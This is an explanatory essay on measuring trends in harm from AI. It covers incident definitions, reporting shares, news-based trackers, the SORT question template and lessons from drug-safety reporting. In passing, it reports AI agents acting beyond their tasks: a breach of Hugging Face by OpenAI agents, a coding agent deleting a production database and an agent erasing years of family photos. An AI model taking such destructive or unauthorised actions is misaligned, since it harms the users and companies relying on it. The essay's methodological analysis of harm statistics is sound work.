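# Measuring whether harm from deployed AI is declining

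## What it means to say that AI harm is declining

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems drive cars, screen job applicants, answer medical questions and write messages for criminals, and some of these uses hurt people. Measuring that harm means estimating how often it happens and whether it is becoming more or less common. Public-health agencies do the same for diseases, and road-safety agencies do it for crashes. This work is much newer for AI, and many of the figures come from public databases that collect news stories about AI failures. Companies, regulators and journalists use such figures to argue that AI is becoming safer or more dangerous.

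AI harm has been described as both rising and falling over the same years. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate advanced AI, cites an "acceleration of documented harm", from 149 recorded incidents in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. These counts come from Stanford University's yearly AI Index report. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found that incidents per unit of use fell by more than 80% over the same three years. They took this as a sign that the most capable systems are becoming more reliable per unit of use. Both figures can be correct, because the first is a count and the second is a count divided by an amount of use. Someone who hears only that harm is "rising" or "falling" cannot tell which measure is meant.

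### Incidents and hazards

Most of these counts measure AI incidents, which different organisations define differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a definition that Perset and Aranda drew up with its expert group in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to people's health, including mental health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident but has not yet done so.

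The AI Incident Database, a public archive to which volunteers submit news reports, uses different criteria. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, count as an incident any alleged "harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system is implicated. Editors consider a system implicated if the particular harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the only or main cause, and the database does not rule on whether the allegation is true.

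The two definitions can classify the same event differently. Suppose a caller uses a cloned voice to talk a customer into a bank transfer, and a bank clerk steps in just in time. If well documented, this is a near harm, which the AI Incident Database counts as an incident. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. The trend in "AI incidents" can therefore differ between the two sources even if both record every event.

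Laws also affect which incidents get counted. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes how AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the event fell short of the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, but OpenAI still notified the authorities in the European Union. Readers of a chart of California's mandatory reports couldn't tell that this breach had been left out.

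Any statistic about AI harm needs a case definition, a written rule for which events count, and that rule has to stay the same from year to year.

### What a count of reports is made of

Treat each conversation that someone holds with a chatbot as one opportunity for harm. The number of opportunities is the exposure. For driverless cars the natural unit would be miles, and for a hiring tool it would be decisions about applicants. Some of the opportunities end in harm, and the number of harmful events per unit of exposure is the harm rate. Exposure times harm rate gives total harm, which covers every harmful event in a population over a period, including those that nobody ever reported. A database or complaints office learns of only a fraction of them, its reporting share. Put together:

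reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting share

An invented example shows how far the parts can drift from one another.

| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 1 billion | 3 billion | × 3 |
| Harm rate (harms per million conversations) | 10 | 5 | × ½ |
| Total harm | 10,000 | 15,000 | × 1.5 |
| Reporting share | 1% | 2% | × 2 |
| Reports | 100 | 300 | × 3 |

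From year one to year two, reports triple and total harm rises by half, but the harm rate per conversation falls by half. A newspaper could truthfully print that reports had tripled while the company truthfully said that its product had become twice as safe.

An analyst who has only the bottom row cannot work out the rows above it. Reports would also rise from 100 to 300 if use and reporting stayed the same and the harm rate tripled, giving 30,000 harms in year two, or if the only change was that people became three times as likely to report. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) gives the example of a doubled count, which could mean that systems fail more often, that reporting has improved, that detection has improved or that deployment has doubled. In the identity, the reporting share covers both reporting and detection. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health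 Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same three unknowns, which are use, the harm rate and the reporting share, and concludes that incident databases cannot measure risk without the other numbers.

The OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) observes that reported incidents and hazards become more frequent as AI uptake grows. We should therefore expect the count to rise when a technology is spreading fast, even if it is slowly getting safer.

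Dividing reports by exposure only partly fixes the problem, because the result is the harm rate multiplied by the share of harms that get reported. In the example, there were 100 reports per billion conversations in year one and 300 per three billion in year two. The ratio is the same, so an analyst would conclude that nothing had changed, even though the risk per conversation had halved. Reports per use can also fall without any improvement in safety if the public gets used to AI mishaps and stops reporting them.

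A drop in reporting could explain some of the 80% fall that Trout and colleagues found in the ratio of incidents to use, which ended 2025 at 19.6% of its 2023 level. Their incident figure draws partly on the AI Incident Database, and they suspect that growing underreporting outweighs the extra attention AI now attracts. For reporting alone to produce the fall, the share of incidents reported would have had to shrink to about a fifth of its earlier level in two years, which seems unlikely. Other parts of the incident figure, such as the number of accounts that companies ban, probably push the ratio upwards. Their conclusion that use grew faster than incidents is therefore plausible, but it is unknown how much of the fall reflects a lower rate of harm.

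If the share of harm that gets reported stays constant, it cancels when an analyst compares two years, so the analyst doesn't need to know what it is. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, cite survey research in which about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private American complaints organisation. At that rate, there are roughly 21 victims for each complaint, and as long as the rate holds, a 30% rise in complaints means a 30% rise in victims. If the rate rises to 6% while the number of victims stays the same, complaints rise by a quarter.

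If each harmful event has a 1% chance of reaching the database, independently of the others, there is about a 37% chance that a hundred such events will produce no reports. Abraham and colleagues therefore treat a harm type with no recorded incidents only as "absence of evidence".

### Four meanings of "declining"

Even if all the quantities in the identity were known, "AI harm is declining" would be ambiguous, because it can express four different claims.

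Saying that AI harm is declining may mean that there are fewer harmful events. This is the meaning that matters to those who deal with the consequences, such as a hospital, a fraud squad or a crisis line planning next year's staff. In the example, the claim is false in this sense, because the number of cases rises from 10,000 to 15,000.

An engineer who has just changed a safeguard, or a person deciding whether to try the product, cares more about harm per use. Insurers want this measure too. Trout and colleagues say they were looking for AI's equivalent of road deaths per vehicle-mile. Their glossary includes a distinction from law and economics between the level of care someone takes in an activity and the level of the activity itself. The harm rate mostly reflects care, while total harm reflects both. Total harm therefore rises if a company takes enough care to halve its harm rate but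 triples its traffic.

The third claim is that there are fewer harms per person in the population, the measure public health usually uses. If the people in the example live in a country of 200 million, harm rises from 50 to 75 per million inhabitants. Over two years in a single country, this rate will move almost exactly with total harm, so it is more useful for comparing age groups or countries of different sizes. It also counts victims who never used the technology, which matters for harms such as fake sexual images.

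Finally, a speaker may mean that net harm is falling. Net harm is the harm involving AI minus the harm that would have occurred without it. A legislator deciding whether to restrict a product needs this figure, since a ban removes the benefits along with the damage. To continue the example, assume that 4 in every million of these conversations would have ended in the same harm if the person had turned to a search engine or a friend instead. Net harm is then 6 per million conversations in year one, or 6,000 events, and 1 per million in year two, or 3,000. Net harm falls by half while total harm rises by half. If the rate without AI were 6 per million, net harm in year two would be minus 3,000, meaning that the chatbot prevented more harm than it caused. These results depend on the rate without AI, which nobody observes directly. Santoro notes that even a clean rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted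 medical decision could not show whether AI caused them; that requires a controlled comparison with unassisted care.

People tend to want the measure of harm that suits their work. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 professionals in AI risk and safety. Staff of advocacy groups said that demonstrating increasing harm would make their case more persuasive. In a period of fast growth, total harm is the natural figure for that purpose. Interviewees in financial services hoped for trends that could inform insurance underwriting, which calls for something closer to a rate. Neither preference is dishonest, but a statistic's user should ask why its producer chose that denominator.

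### Turning a claim into a question

Mengesha and colleagues propose a template, called SORT, for making claims about harm testable: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject (who or what is at risk), O is the opportunity (what exposes the subject to harm), R is the risk event that the analyst will count, and T is the timeframe. The completed sentence, which they call a monitoring question, specifies both the numerator (the events, R) and the denominator (the exposure, defined by S and O).

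Consider the claim that chatbots are leading fewer people to self-harm. It could become any of these:

1. Among conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm from a conversational AI system, in how many does the system encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it, per calendar year?
2. Among US residents aged 13 to 17 who use an AI companion at least once a week, how many receive hospital treatment for self-harm, per calendar year?
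3. Among US residents with internet access, how many die by suicide in cases where a coroner's report mentions a chatbot, per calendar year?

Mengesha and colleagues work through the first of these, which concerns the system's conduct. A better-trained model should improve the answer within months, and a company could check this in its own logs. But the events counted are bad replies, which may or may not lead to injury, so many of them would be hazards under the OECD's definition.

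The second question is about how many injuries occur, whatever their cause. The count therefore includes some teenagers who would have harmed themselves anyway. If companion apps become popular among teenagers who were already struggling, the count will rise even if the apps do no harm, and possibly even if they help.

Deaths are the most serious outcome, and the third question is closest to what most people have in mind. It is also the most affected by changes in reporting. For example, coroners who start searching phones for chatbot transcripts will find more of them. The three answers could easily move in different directions in the same year, so a company, a children's charity and a newspaper could each cite a different one and be correct.

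A more precise question can also be harder to answer. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a question only about teenagers who died by suicide with a language model's assistance. A search of an incident database would return few full matches and many partial ones, such as cases involving adults or attempts that the person survived. They treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the question may be too narrow. Their procedure for counting incidents from a database is to give no answer if either period has fewer than three full matches.

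SORT is modelled on PICO, a template doctors use to frame clinical questions in terms of patient, intervention, comparison and outcome, but SORT has no slot for the comparison. It can express the first three meanings of "declining", but net harm requires asking a second question about similar people without the AI system and subtracting the second answer from the first.

### Four trajectories

Once the question is fixed and there are two periods to compare, Mengesha and colleagues sort the result by whether exposure is growing and whether harm per unit of exposure is growing. The last column below, which is not part of their scheme, follows from multiplying the other two.

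| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm rate | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | up | up | up |
| Mitigating | up | down | up or down |
| Concentrating | down | up | up or down |
| Receding | down | down | down |

When the evidence cannot establish one of the trends, the result is "unclassifiable", which they regard as a finding in its own right. They can also attach probabilities to the labels. Each label comes with a suggested response. For "escalating", it is urgent attention and perhaps regulation. "Concentrating" means that fewer people face the danger but those who do fare worse, so the suggested response is to target protection at them.

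"Mitigating" is the label most likely to mislead, since in ordinary English it suggests that the problem is shrinking. The invented chatbot example is a mitigating case, yet its total harm grew by half. Total harm also rose in the estimate that Mengesha and colleagues make for their own self-harm question, which is another mitigating case. If exposure triples, the harm rate must fall by more than two-thirds for total harm to fall. The usage index that Trout and colleagues built rose about nineteenfold between 2023 and 2025, or a little over fourfold a year. At that pace, the harm rate would have to drop by more than three-quarters every year to hold total harm steady.

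Mengesha and colleagues state that the labels don't indicate the absolute scale of a harm, and that a concentrating harm at a high level may deserve more urgent attention than an escalating one at a low level. Their suggestion that a mitigating trend means existing safeguards are working is less convincing. The safeguards may be working, but a harm rate also falls when a product spreads from a few heavy users to millions of casual users who were never at much risk, even if the safeguards haven't changed.

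### Why one index will not do

So far the example has involved a single kind of harm, but a claim about "AI harm" in general covers deaths, stolen savings, wrongful arrests and damaged reputations. These are hard to add up. Perset and Aranda list type, severity, reversibility and whether the harm can be quantified among the ways such harms differ. Financial losses are already measured in money, while psychological harm is harder to assess than physical harm, and giving it a monetary value is harder still.

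Adding different kinds of harm together requires weighting them, and the weights can decide whether the total rises or falls. Suppose that AI-related deaths fall from 20 to 10 in a year while losses to AI-assisted fraud rise from $10 million to $30 million. An index of total harm will fall if it values a death at more than $2 million and rise if it values a death at less. Better data will not settle which weights to use, because the disagreement is about values. Even a plain count of incidents gives every event the same weight, so the most common kind of harm, often a minor one, largely determines the trend.

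Grading harm by severity helps, but only somewhat. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to rate each event in the AI Incident Database on 13 categories of harm, with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. One incident can do several kinds of harm, so adding up the categories counts some incidents more than once. The levels also only rank harms; they don't set how many moderate injuries equal one catastrophic one.

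The index behind the 80% fall has weak validity, by Trout and colleagues' own account. It averages four series, each scaled to its own starting value: publicly reported incidents, lawsuits, and the enforcement figures of OpenAI and of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. By 2025 the index stood at 3.77 times its 2023 level, but it would have been 2.54 times without the OpenAI series and 5.94 times without the public incidents. The ratio of the index to usage fell in 44 of the 45 combinations they tried, so the direction does not depend on any one series. The index mixes harms that happened with misuse that companies caught in time, so it rises when a company gets better at catching misuse. It also cannot show how the losses are distributed, so a falling average can hide more serious harm in the worst cases. They note in the same report that these cases have become more serious,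 from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025.

Some harms have no event to count, so such an index doesn't change when they get better or worse. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, names growing dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional disturbance as harms that build up slowly and seldom produce anything reportable. The MIT tracker also leaves out job losses spread across an economy. Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys and data from the platforms for harms too diffuse or private for anyone to report. A yearly survey can measure, for example, how many teenagers feel unable to stop using a companion app.

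## Counting harm from news-based incident trackers

Incident trackers are the easiest place to get a number for AI harm. They are free, they cover every kind of AI system, and journalists quote them. Using figures from the AI Incident Database, Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that AI-related incidents had risen by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the count for 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October. The meaning of such a rise depends on how events get into the database.

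### From event to entry

An entry in the AI Incident Database begins when someone uses a public web form to submit the link, text and date of a news article, court filing or other public document. Atherton and McGregor distinguish reports, the source documents, from incidents, the events they describe. An editor checks whether the event is already in the database. If it is, the editor adds the document to the existing incident as another report, and does the same with a later lawsuit or regulator's notice. Continued coverage of an event therefore doesn't by itself increase the number of incidents.

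If the event is new, the editor checks for five things: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. Forecasts normally fail, as do errors that occurred only in a testing lab, routine service outages, and trend statistics that nobody can break down into individual events. The editor then writes a short description, names the developer, the deployer and those harmed, and dates the incident to the day the harm happened. If the sources don't show that day, the editor may use the date of a lawsuit or, as a last resort, of the article.

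Because of this dating rule, an incident that an editor adds today can belong to 2023, so the totals for past years keep growing. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, warns that its yearly totals may not match the database's current ones for this reason. The latest year is usually the least complete, so a chart drawn in January can show a dip that disappears by summer. Abraham and colleagues analysed 75 self-driving-car incidents and found an average reporting delay of 170 days. The delay curve they fitted implies a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports pull the average up.

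The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, or AIM, doesn't depend on volunteers. Software builds it from the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the raw material comes from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The monitor's software then goes through these steps:

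1. It retrieves the events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI concept, such as machine learning or facial recognition. There are about 1,000 of these a day.
2. A small language model reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem to involve neither an incident nor a hazard. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label among them. If it looked like an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, it becomes a hazard.
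4. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the country and type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries and asks a language model whether any of them belongs with the new event. If none does, the monitor gains an entry.

This process runs every day on events one to four days old, and the software keeps adding articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that articles published later are likely to become a separate event. A lawsuit filed a year after a death can therefore produce a second entry, whereas an editor at the AI Incident Database would add it to the first.

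The OECD has used this method since November 2024. Before then it used older machine-learning techniques, and it has begun relabelling the earlier entries. Unless that work is complete, any difference between 2023 and 2025 partly reflects the change in classifier.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) as the other prominent database of this kind. Like the AI Incident Database, it takes public submissions, which editors review. The MIT tracker only relabels the AI Incident Database's entries, so its charts have the same gaps.

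### What one entry stands for

The OECD's monitor, *AIM*, is much larger than the AI Incident Database. It held about 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. According to Stanford HAI, its monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026. Its six-month average was 326 a month, nearly as many as the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025 (362). The gap is partly because the monitor covers news in many languages and partly because of what its software accepts as an entry.

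Of 17 consecutive entries dated 4 and 5 December 2026, 11 were hazards. One recorded a speech in which Blaise Metreweli, the head of the British intelligence service MI6, warned of catastrophic AI risks. Others recorded warnings by the investor Jaan Tallinn and by Bill Gates, and a $10 million fund that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance launched to prepare for AI-driven threats to encryption. Two covered the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. A speech can be recorded as a hazard even if the danger it describes has not grown, so the number of hazards will go up whenever prominent people talk more about AI risk.

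The monitor classed the other six entries as incidents, but three of them concerned general conditions: a surge of AI-written phishing emails in Hungary, an estimate of what AI-enabled fraud costs Brazil, and new Chinese rules on insider trading. A fourth was a romance scam against an 81-year-old man in Taiwan, which bank staff and police stopped before he lost any money. The OECD's definition makes that a near miss, and therefore a hazard. The remaining two were a case of exam cheating in South Korea and one of copied fabric designs in Vietnam. Two days are far too few to give an error rate, and these fell in a week of alarming news about encryption. Still, anyone who cites the monitor's total should first remove the hazards and then read a sample of what remains.

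Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for cases involving chatbots and self-harm, and found eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and entries that described a general problem, one individual case remained from 2024 and three from 2025. That difference of two cases is too small to establish a trend.

One entry can also represent many harms. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care. Editors could treat this as one incident or as one per family, and it is unclear when the harm began or ended. If they treat it as one incident, it adds no more to the yearly total than a Tencent chatbot insulting a user who wanted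 help with code, which is one of the records for early 2026 in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

### Six filters

Six things have to happen before a harm shows up in a news-based tracker. Some harms are lost at each step, and together the steps determine the tracker's reporting share.

| Filter | What has to happen | A harm that drops out here |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | A lender's model quotes a woman a high interest rate, and she never learns that similar customers pay less |
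| Attribution | Someone connects the harm with AI | A man loses his savings to a caller and never suspects that the voice was a clone |
| Recording | Someone writes it down | A girl finds fake nude pictures of herself and tells only a friend |
| Disclosure | The record becomes public | A hospital investigates an AI error and settles with the patient in confidence |
| Capture | The tracker's editors or software find the public record | A local newspaper exposes a fake medical advertisement, but no editor reads its language |
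| Scope | The event meets the tracker's rules | A survey finds that many teenagers feel dependent on a companion app, but it identifies no event |

A harm has to get through all six stages to be counted, so the pass rates multiply. If half of the remaining harms get through each stage, the tracker records 0.5⁶ of all harms, or about 1.6%. If every pass rate rises to 60%, it records 4.7%, so the count triples with no increase in harm.

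The pass rates will probably change over time. As people learn what a cloned voice sounds like, they should attribute more harm to AI, which raises the count. People can also wrongly blame AI for an image or a decision that had nothing to do with it. Richards and colleagues point out that the media favour surprising or controversial events, so a type of harm may get less coverage as it becomes routine, which would lower the count. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, found that reports about robots dropped sharply after 2018 while reports about self-driving cars kept growing. They interpreted this as a shift in journalists' interests.

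Disclosure depends heavily on companies, which seldom volunteer information. Since 2023, the AI Incident Database's editors have tried to collect official responses from the developers and deployers involved in incidents. Richards and colleagues checked the 163 reports that editors had tagged as responses and found that 97% did not meet the database's own definition. Many were reactions from victims, parents or legislators, and others were quotes that journalists or regulators had requested.

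According to Mengesha and colleagues, submitters at the capture stage send in only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report, and almost all of those come from English-language sources. They say the combined effect is that news-based databases contain too many acute, dramatic events and too few chronic, diffuse ones.

### How editors' effort moves the count

Editors of the AI Incident Database find much of its material themselves. Richards and colleagues examined all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database as of March 2025. Most submitters had sent one report, but a handful had sent hundreds, and the most active of these were current or former editors. One prolific submitter said they stop looking for more articles on an incident when new ones add nothing of interest or when they run out of time. Seven incidents involved ShotSpotter, a system police use to locate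 gunfire. Richards and colleagues suspect that the prominence of police technology in the data may partly reflect the choices of a small team of editors.

A targeted search can change incident counts for past years. Between February and April 2026 the database gained 109 incidents. Atherton had been searching news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and the rest of south-eastern Europe for cases that earlier searches had missed. The cases found included a 2023 fake video of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić, three similar 2024 videos of Croatian public figures, and three fake medical advertisements from Bulgaria, also from 2024. The largest category was scams that use synthetic media, and nine of its 22 records came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia or Bulgaria.

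A chart of new entries by month would show a wave of Balkan fraud in spring 2026, although most of these scams were more than a year old. Charting by event date avoids that mistake, but earlier years' totals change as old cases are added. Adding the six Croatian and Bulgarian cases from 2024 to that year's total of 233 reduces the increase between 2024 and 2025 from 55% to 51%. This correction is small, but it came from one editor's search in one region, and a similar effort in Hindi, Portuguese or Indonesian could have a much larger effect.

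Incident counts can fall because too little effort went into collecting reports. Chen and colleagues note that the database took in fewer reports in 2022, and they attribute this to limits in data collection rather than to a decline in incidents. The 50% yearly growth that Booth reported starts from 2022. Unless editors had added the missing reports before Booth reported that figure, some of the growth came from data collection returning to normal.

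### Why a share of the news is not a harm rate

The OECD says on the monitor's front page that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have gone down as a share of all AI news. A raw count of incidents does need to be adjusted for the growth of AI, but this share is based on the number of news events about AI, which is a poor substitute for the number of times people use it.

Suppose the monitor has 200 incidents among 10,000 AI events in one year and 300 among 20,000 in the next. The share falls from 2% to 1.5%, but if people used AI the same amount in both years, incidents per use rose by half. A big stock-market listing or a popular new model can lower the share by adding AI stories to the news, even when harm hasn't fallen.

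If newspapers doubled their coverage of everything to do with AI, the number of reported incidents would double, but their share of AI news would stay the same. A rising share would therefore suggest that journalists were paying more attention to harm relative to other AI news. The share has fallen, which suggests that the growth in incidents comes at least partly from growth in AI news generally. The share doesn't show whether AI news grew faster or slower than the use of AI.

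Shares are even harder to interpret when used to compare types of harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, such as child safety, privacy and cyberattacks, and describes each theme's share of coverage as increasing, intermittent or declining. The shares add up to 100%, so a surge in stories about synthetic media lowers the shares of other themes. If privacy stories went from 50 out of 200 to 60 out of 400, their share would fall from 25% to 15% even though their number rose by a fifth.

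The same caution applies to the MIT tracker's finding that the proportion of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. Incidents involving video, voice and image generators have increased so much since 2022 that they now make up around half of the total. That alone would shrink the proportion of every other type, even if AI systems had not become more reliable.

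### A test against California's collision reports

For self-driving cars, researchers can check a news-based tracker against a more complete source. California requires every company that tests these cars on public roads to report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and mileage every year. Companies must report collisions even if no journalist covers them, and those that don't comply face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database month by month.

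The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month. The correlation between the two series was only 0.123, so either one accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Late reporting was not the main reason, since shifting one series against the other by up to six months never raised the correlation above 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

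They also sorted the months into six phases, modelled on the course of an epidemic, which range from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They did this separately for each source, using the level and recent trend of its counts. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the sources achieve:

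kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the database gives essentially no information about which phase the state's data indicate.

The paper describes the period as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74 months. The percentages match an 85-month period, so the error is in the dates.

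The conclusion is also too strong, because the method guarantees much of the disagreement. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the method automatically assigns such months to the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. The state received at least one collision report every month, so its series never enters that phase. The two sources could therefore agree in only the other 39 months, so kappa could not have exceeded about 0.4. They agreed in 13 of those months, compared with about eight expected by chance.

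Small numbers hold the correlation down as well. Imagine that collisions average 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5 (a variance of 25), and that each has a 6% chance of reaching the database, however serious it is. The database would then be an unbiased sample with about 0.6 incidents a month, close to its actual pace. Its expected correlation with the full count would still be far below 1:

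√(0.06 × 25 / (0.06 × 25 + 0.94 × 10)) ≈ 0.37

With so few incidents, the monthly figure varies a lot by chance. The observed correlation of 0.123 is lower than this, but its margin of error is wide. If the months are independent, the 95% interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.33.

The sources also have different thresholds for severity. A company may have to report a scraped bumper to the state, but journalists usually cover an incident only if it involves something like an injury or a blocked ambulance. If scrapes increase with traffic while serious crashes become rarer, an accurate count of serious crashes should diverge from the state's total. A fairer test would use only California collisions above a certain severity, such as those that caused an injury. Abraham and colleagues report no such test. They exclude Teslas and cases outside California only in a later part of their analysis, so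 the series they correlated seems to include crashes that the state's reports don't cover.

The comparison shows that a monthly rise or fall in the news-based count is almost useless as a guide to the number of collisions. It does not show how well the database tracks serious crashes, or whether its yearly totals are more informative than its monthly ones.

Abraham and colleagues also used the state's mileage figures to calculate a rate. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database's raw count was essentially flat, while incidents per million autonomous miles fell by 0.023 a month, or about 1.1 over the four years. They suggest that the number of incidents reflects more driving rather than more danger. But this is weak evidence of a decline, because a slope at least this steep would occur by chance about 27% of the time if the true rate were constant (p = 0.274). The incident count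 also comes from the database rather than the state, so even a statistically significant fall could have meant that journalists had lost interest in minor robotaxi mishaps. Regulators' and companies' own crash data are a better basis for a rate.

### New harms and a minimum count

Defenders of trackers can argue that their main use is spotting new kinds of harm, since an editor who reads the stories can notice a kind that official forms don't yet have a category for. In the batch from early 2026, Atherton noticed an increase in incidents involving AI agents that had permission to act on a user's files or servers. One coding agent reportedly deleted a company's production database while working on a different task, and another agent deleted 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop. There were only seven such records, but they are enough reason for a software company to check its backups.

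Reading the incident reports can also reveal changes that a monthly count obscures. Abraham and colleagues read the self-driving-car reports and identified three turning points for California: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise, which they date from a crash in June 2022, and Cruise's exit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. They present this as evidence that informed people can get more out of the database than an algorithm can. However, they had already charted the state's data in the same paper, so this was not a blind test. The turning points also reflect changes in how many cars were on the road, as they acknowledge, rather than in how dangerous each car was.

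Finding that a type of harm exists does not establish how common it is, and public discussion easily confuses the two. Abraham and colleagues describe a post on the AI Incident Database's blog that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline about fraud on an "industrial scale" and attributed the finding to a study.

Trackers can also supply a minimum. Mengesha and colleagues treat the incidents in a database as a hard lower bound, because the true amount of harm cannot be smaller than the amount recorded. This holds only if the database excludes duplicates, hazards, near misses and false allegations. The minimum may also be far below the total. For self-harm, for example, the individual cases in the OECD's monitor for 2025 involved four people, while Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots responded badly in about 4 million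 conversations that year.

A minimum count can prove that harm has reached a certain level but not that it has declined, because total harm can rise while the recorded part falls. The recorded part is likely to be closest to the total for harms that are rare, public and shocking. For example, reporters would rarely miss a driverless car killing a pedestrian on a city street.

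## Counting harm from complaints and official reports

Many harms that never make the news are still reported to an agency or hotline. A fraud victim complains to the FBI, a hospital tells a regulator about a faulty device, or a platform sends an abuse image to a hotline. These sources hold far more cases than a news-based tracker because a case doesn't have to interest a journalist. But they can still miss harms that nobody detects or attributes to AI, so the share of harms reported is unknown. That share can also shift when a law or reporting form changes, or when one large organization changes how it reports.

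### What drug safety learned from voluntary reports

Drug regulators have worked with this kind of data for decades. In the United States, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects of medicines to the Food and Drug Administration's Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), and those of vaccines to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Most of these reports are spontaneous, meaning that someone chose to file them, rather than researchers finding the cases by searching a sample. The person reporting doesn't need proof that the drug or vaccine caused the reaction.

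Most adverse drug reactions go unreported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers detected reactions in hospitals or general practices, then checked how many had been reported. According to the summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, the median estimate was that 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. That range matters because 100 reports would represent about 560 reactions if 82% go unreported, but 5,000 if 98% do.

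Serious reactions are not reliably reported either. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Canada had 674 episodes in six years, and its national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of them. At one Australian centre, staff reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions. Because reporting rates differ this much, an analyst can't use the rate from one place to correct the count in another.

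The reporting share also changes over time, in ways that drug-safety researchers expect. After a news story about a side effect, patients who had dismissed a symptom connect it with their medicine and report it, so reports surge even if the drug is no more dangerous than before. Reports also tend to peak in the first years after a drug's launch, when doctors are watching it closely, and decline once its side effects are familiar. Pharmacologists call this rise and fall the Weber effect, although later studies have found it for only some drugs. Complaints about a new AI product could follow the same pattern.

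Adding exposure data doesn't separate changes in harm from changes in reporting. *Why are there deadly drugs?* notes that reports to the FDA of serious drug reactions rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than outpatient prescriptions. Growth in prescriptions therefore can't explain the whole rise, but either riskier drugs or more diligent reporting could explain the rest.

What spontaneous reports do well is detect signals, meaning combinations of a drug and a reaction that deserve investigation. One common method compares proportions within the database. Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 reports about a new drug mention liver failure, compared with 1,000 of the 200,000 reports about all other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is

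(30 / 1,000) / (1,000 / 200,000) = 0.03 / 0.005 = 6

Liver failure's share of this drug's reports is six times its share of the other drugs' reports. The method tolerates severe under-reporting because the ratio stays the same even if doctors report only a tenth of the drug's reactions, as long as they report the same fraction of every kind. However, a ratio of 6 doesn't mean that patients on the drug face six times the risk. The calculation doesn't include how many patients took the drug, and the ratio would also rise if the drug caused fewer rashes.

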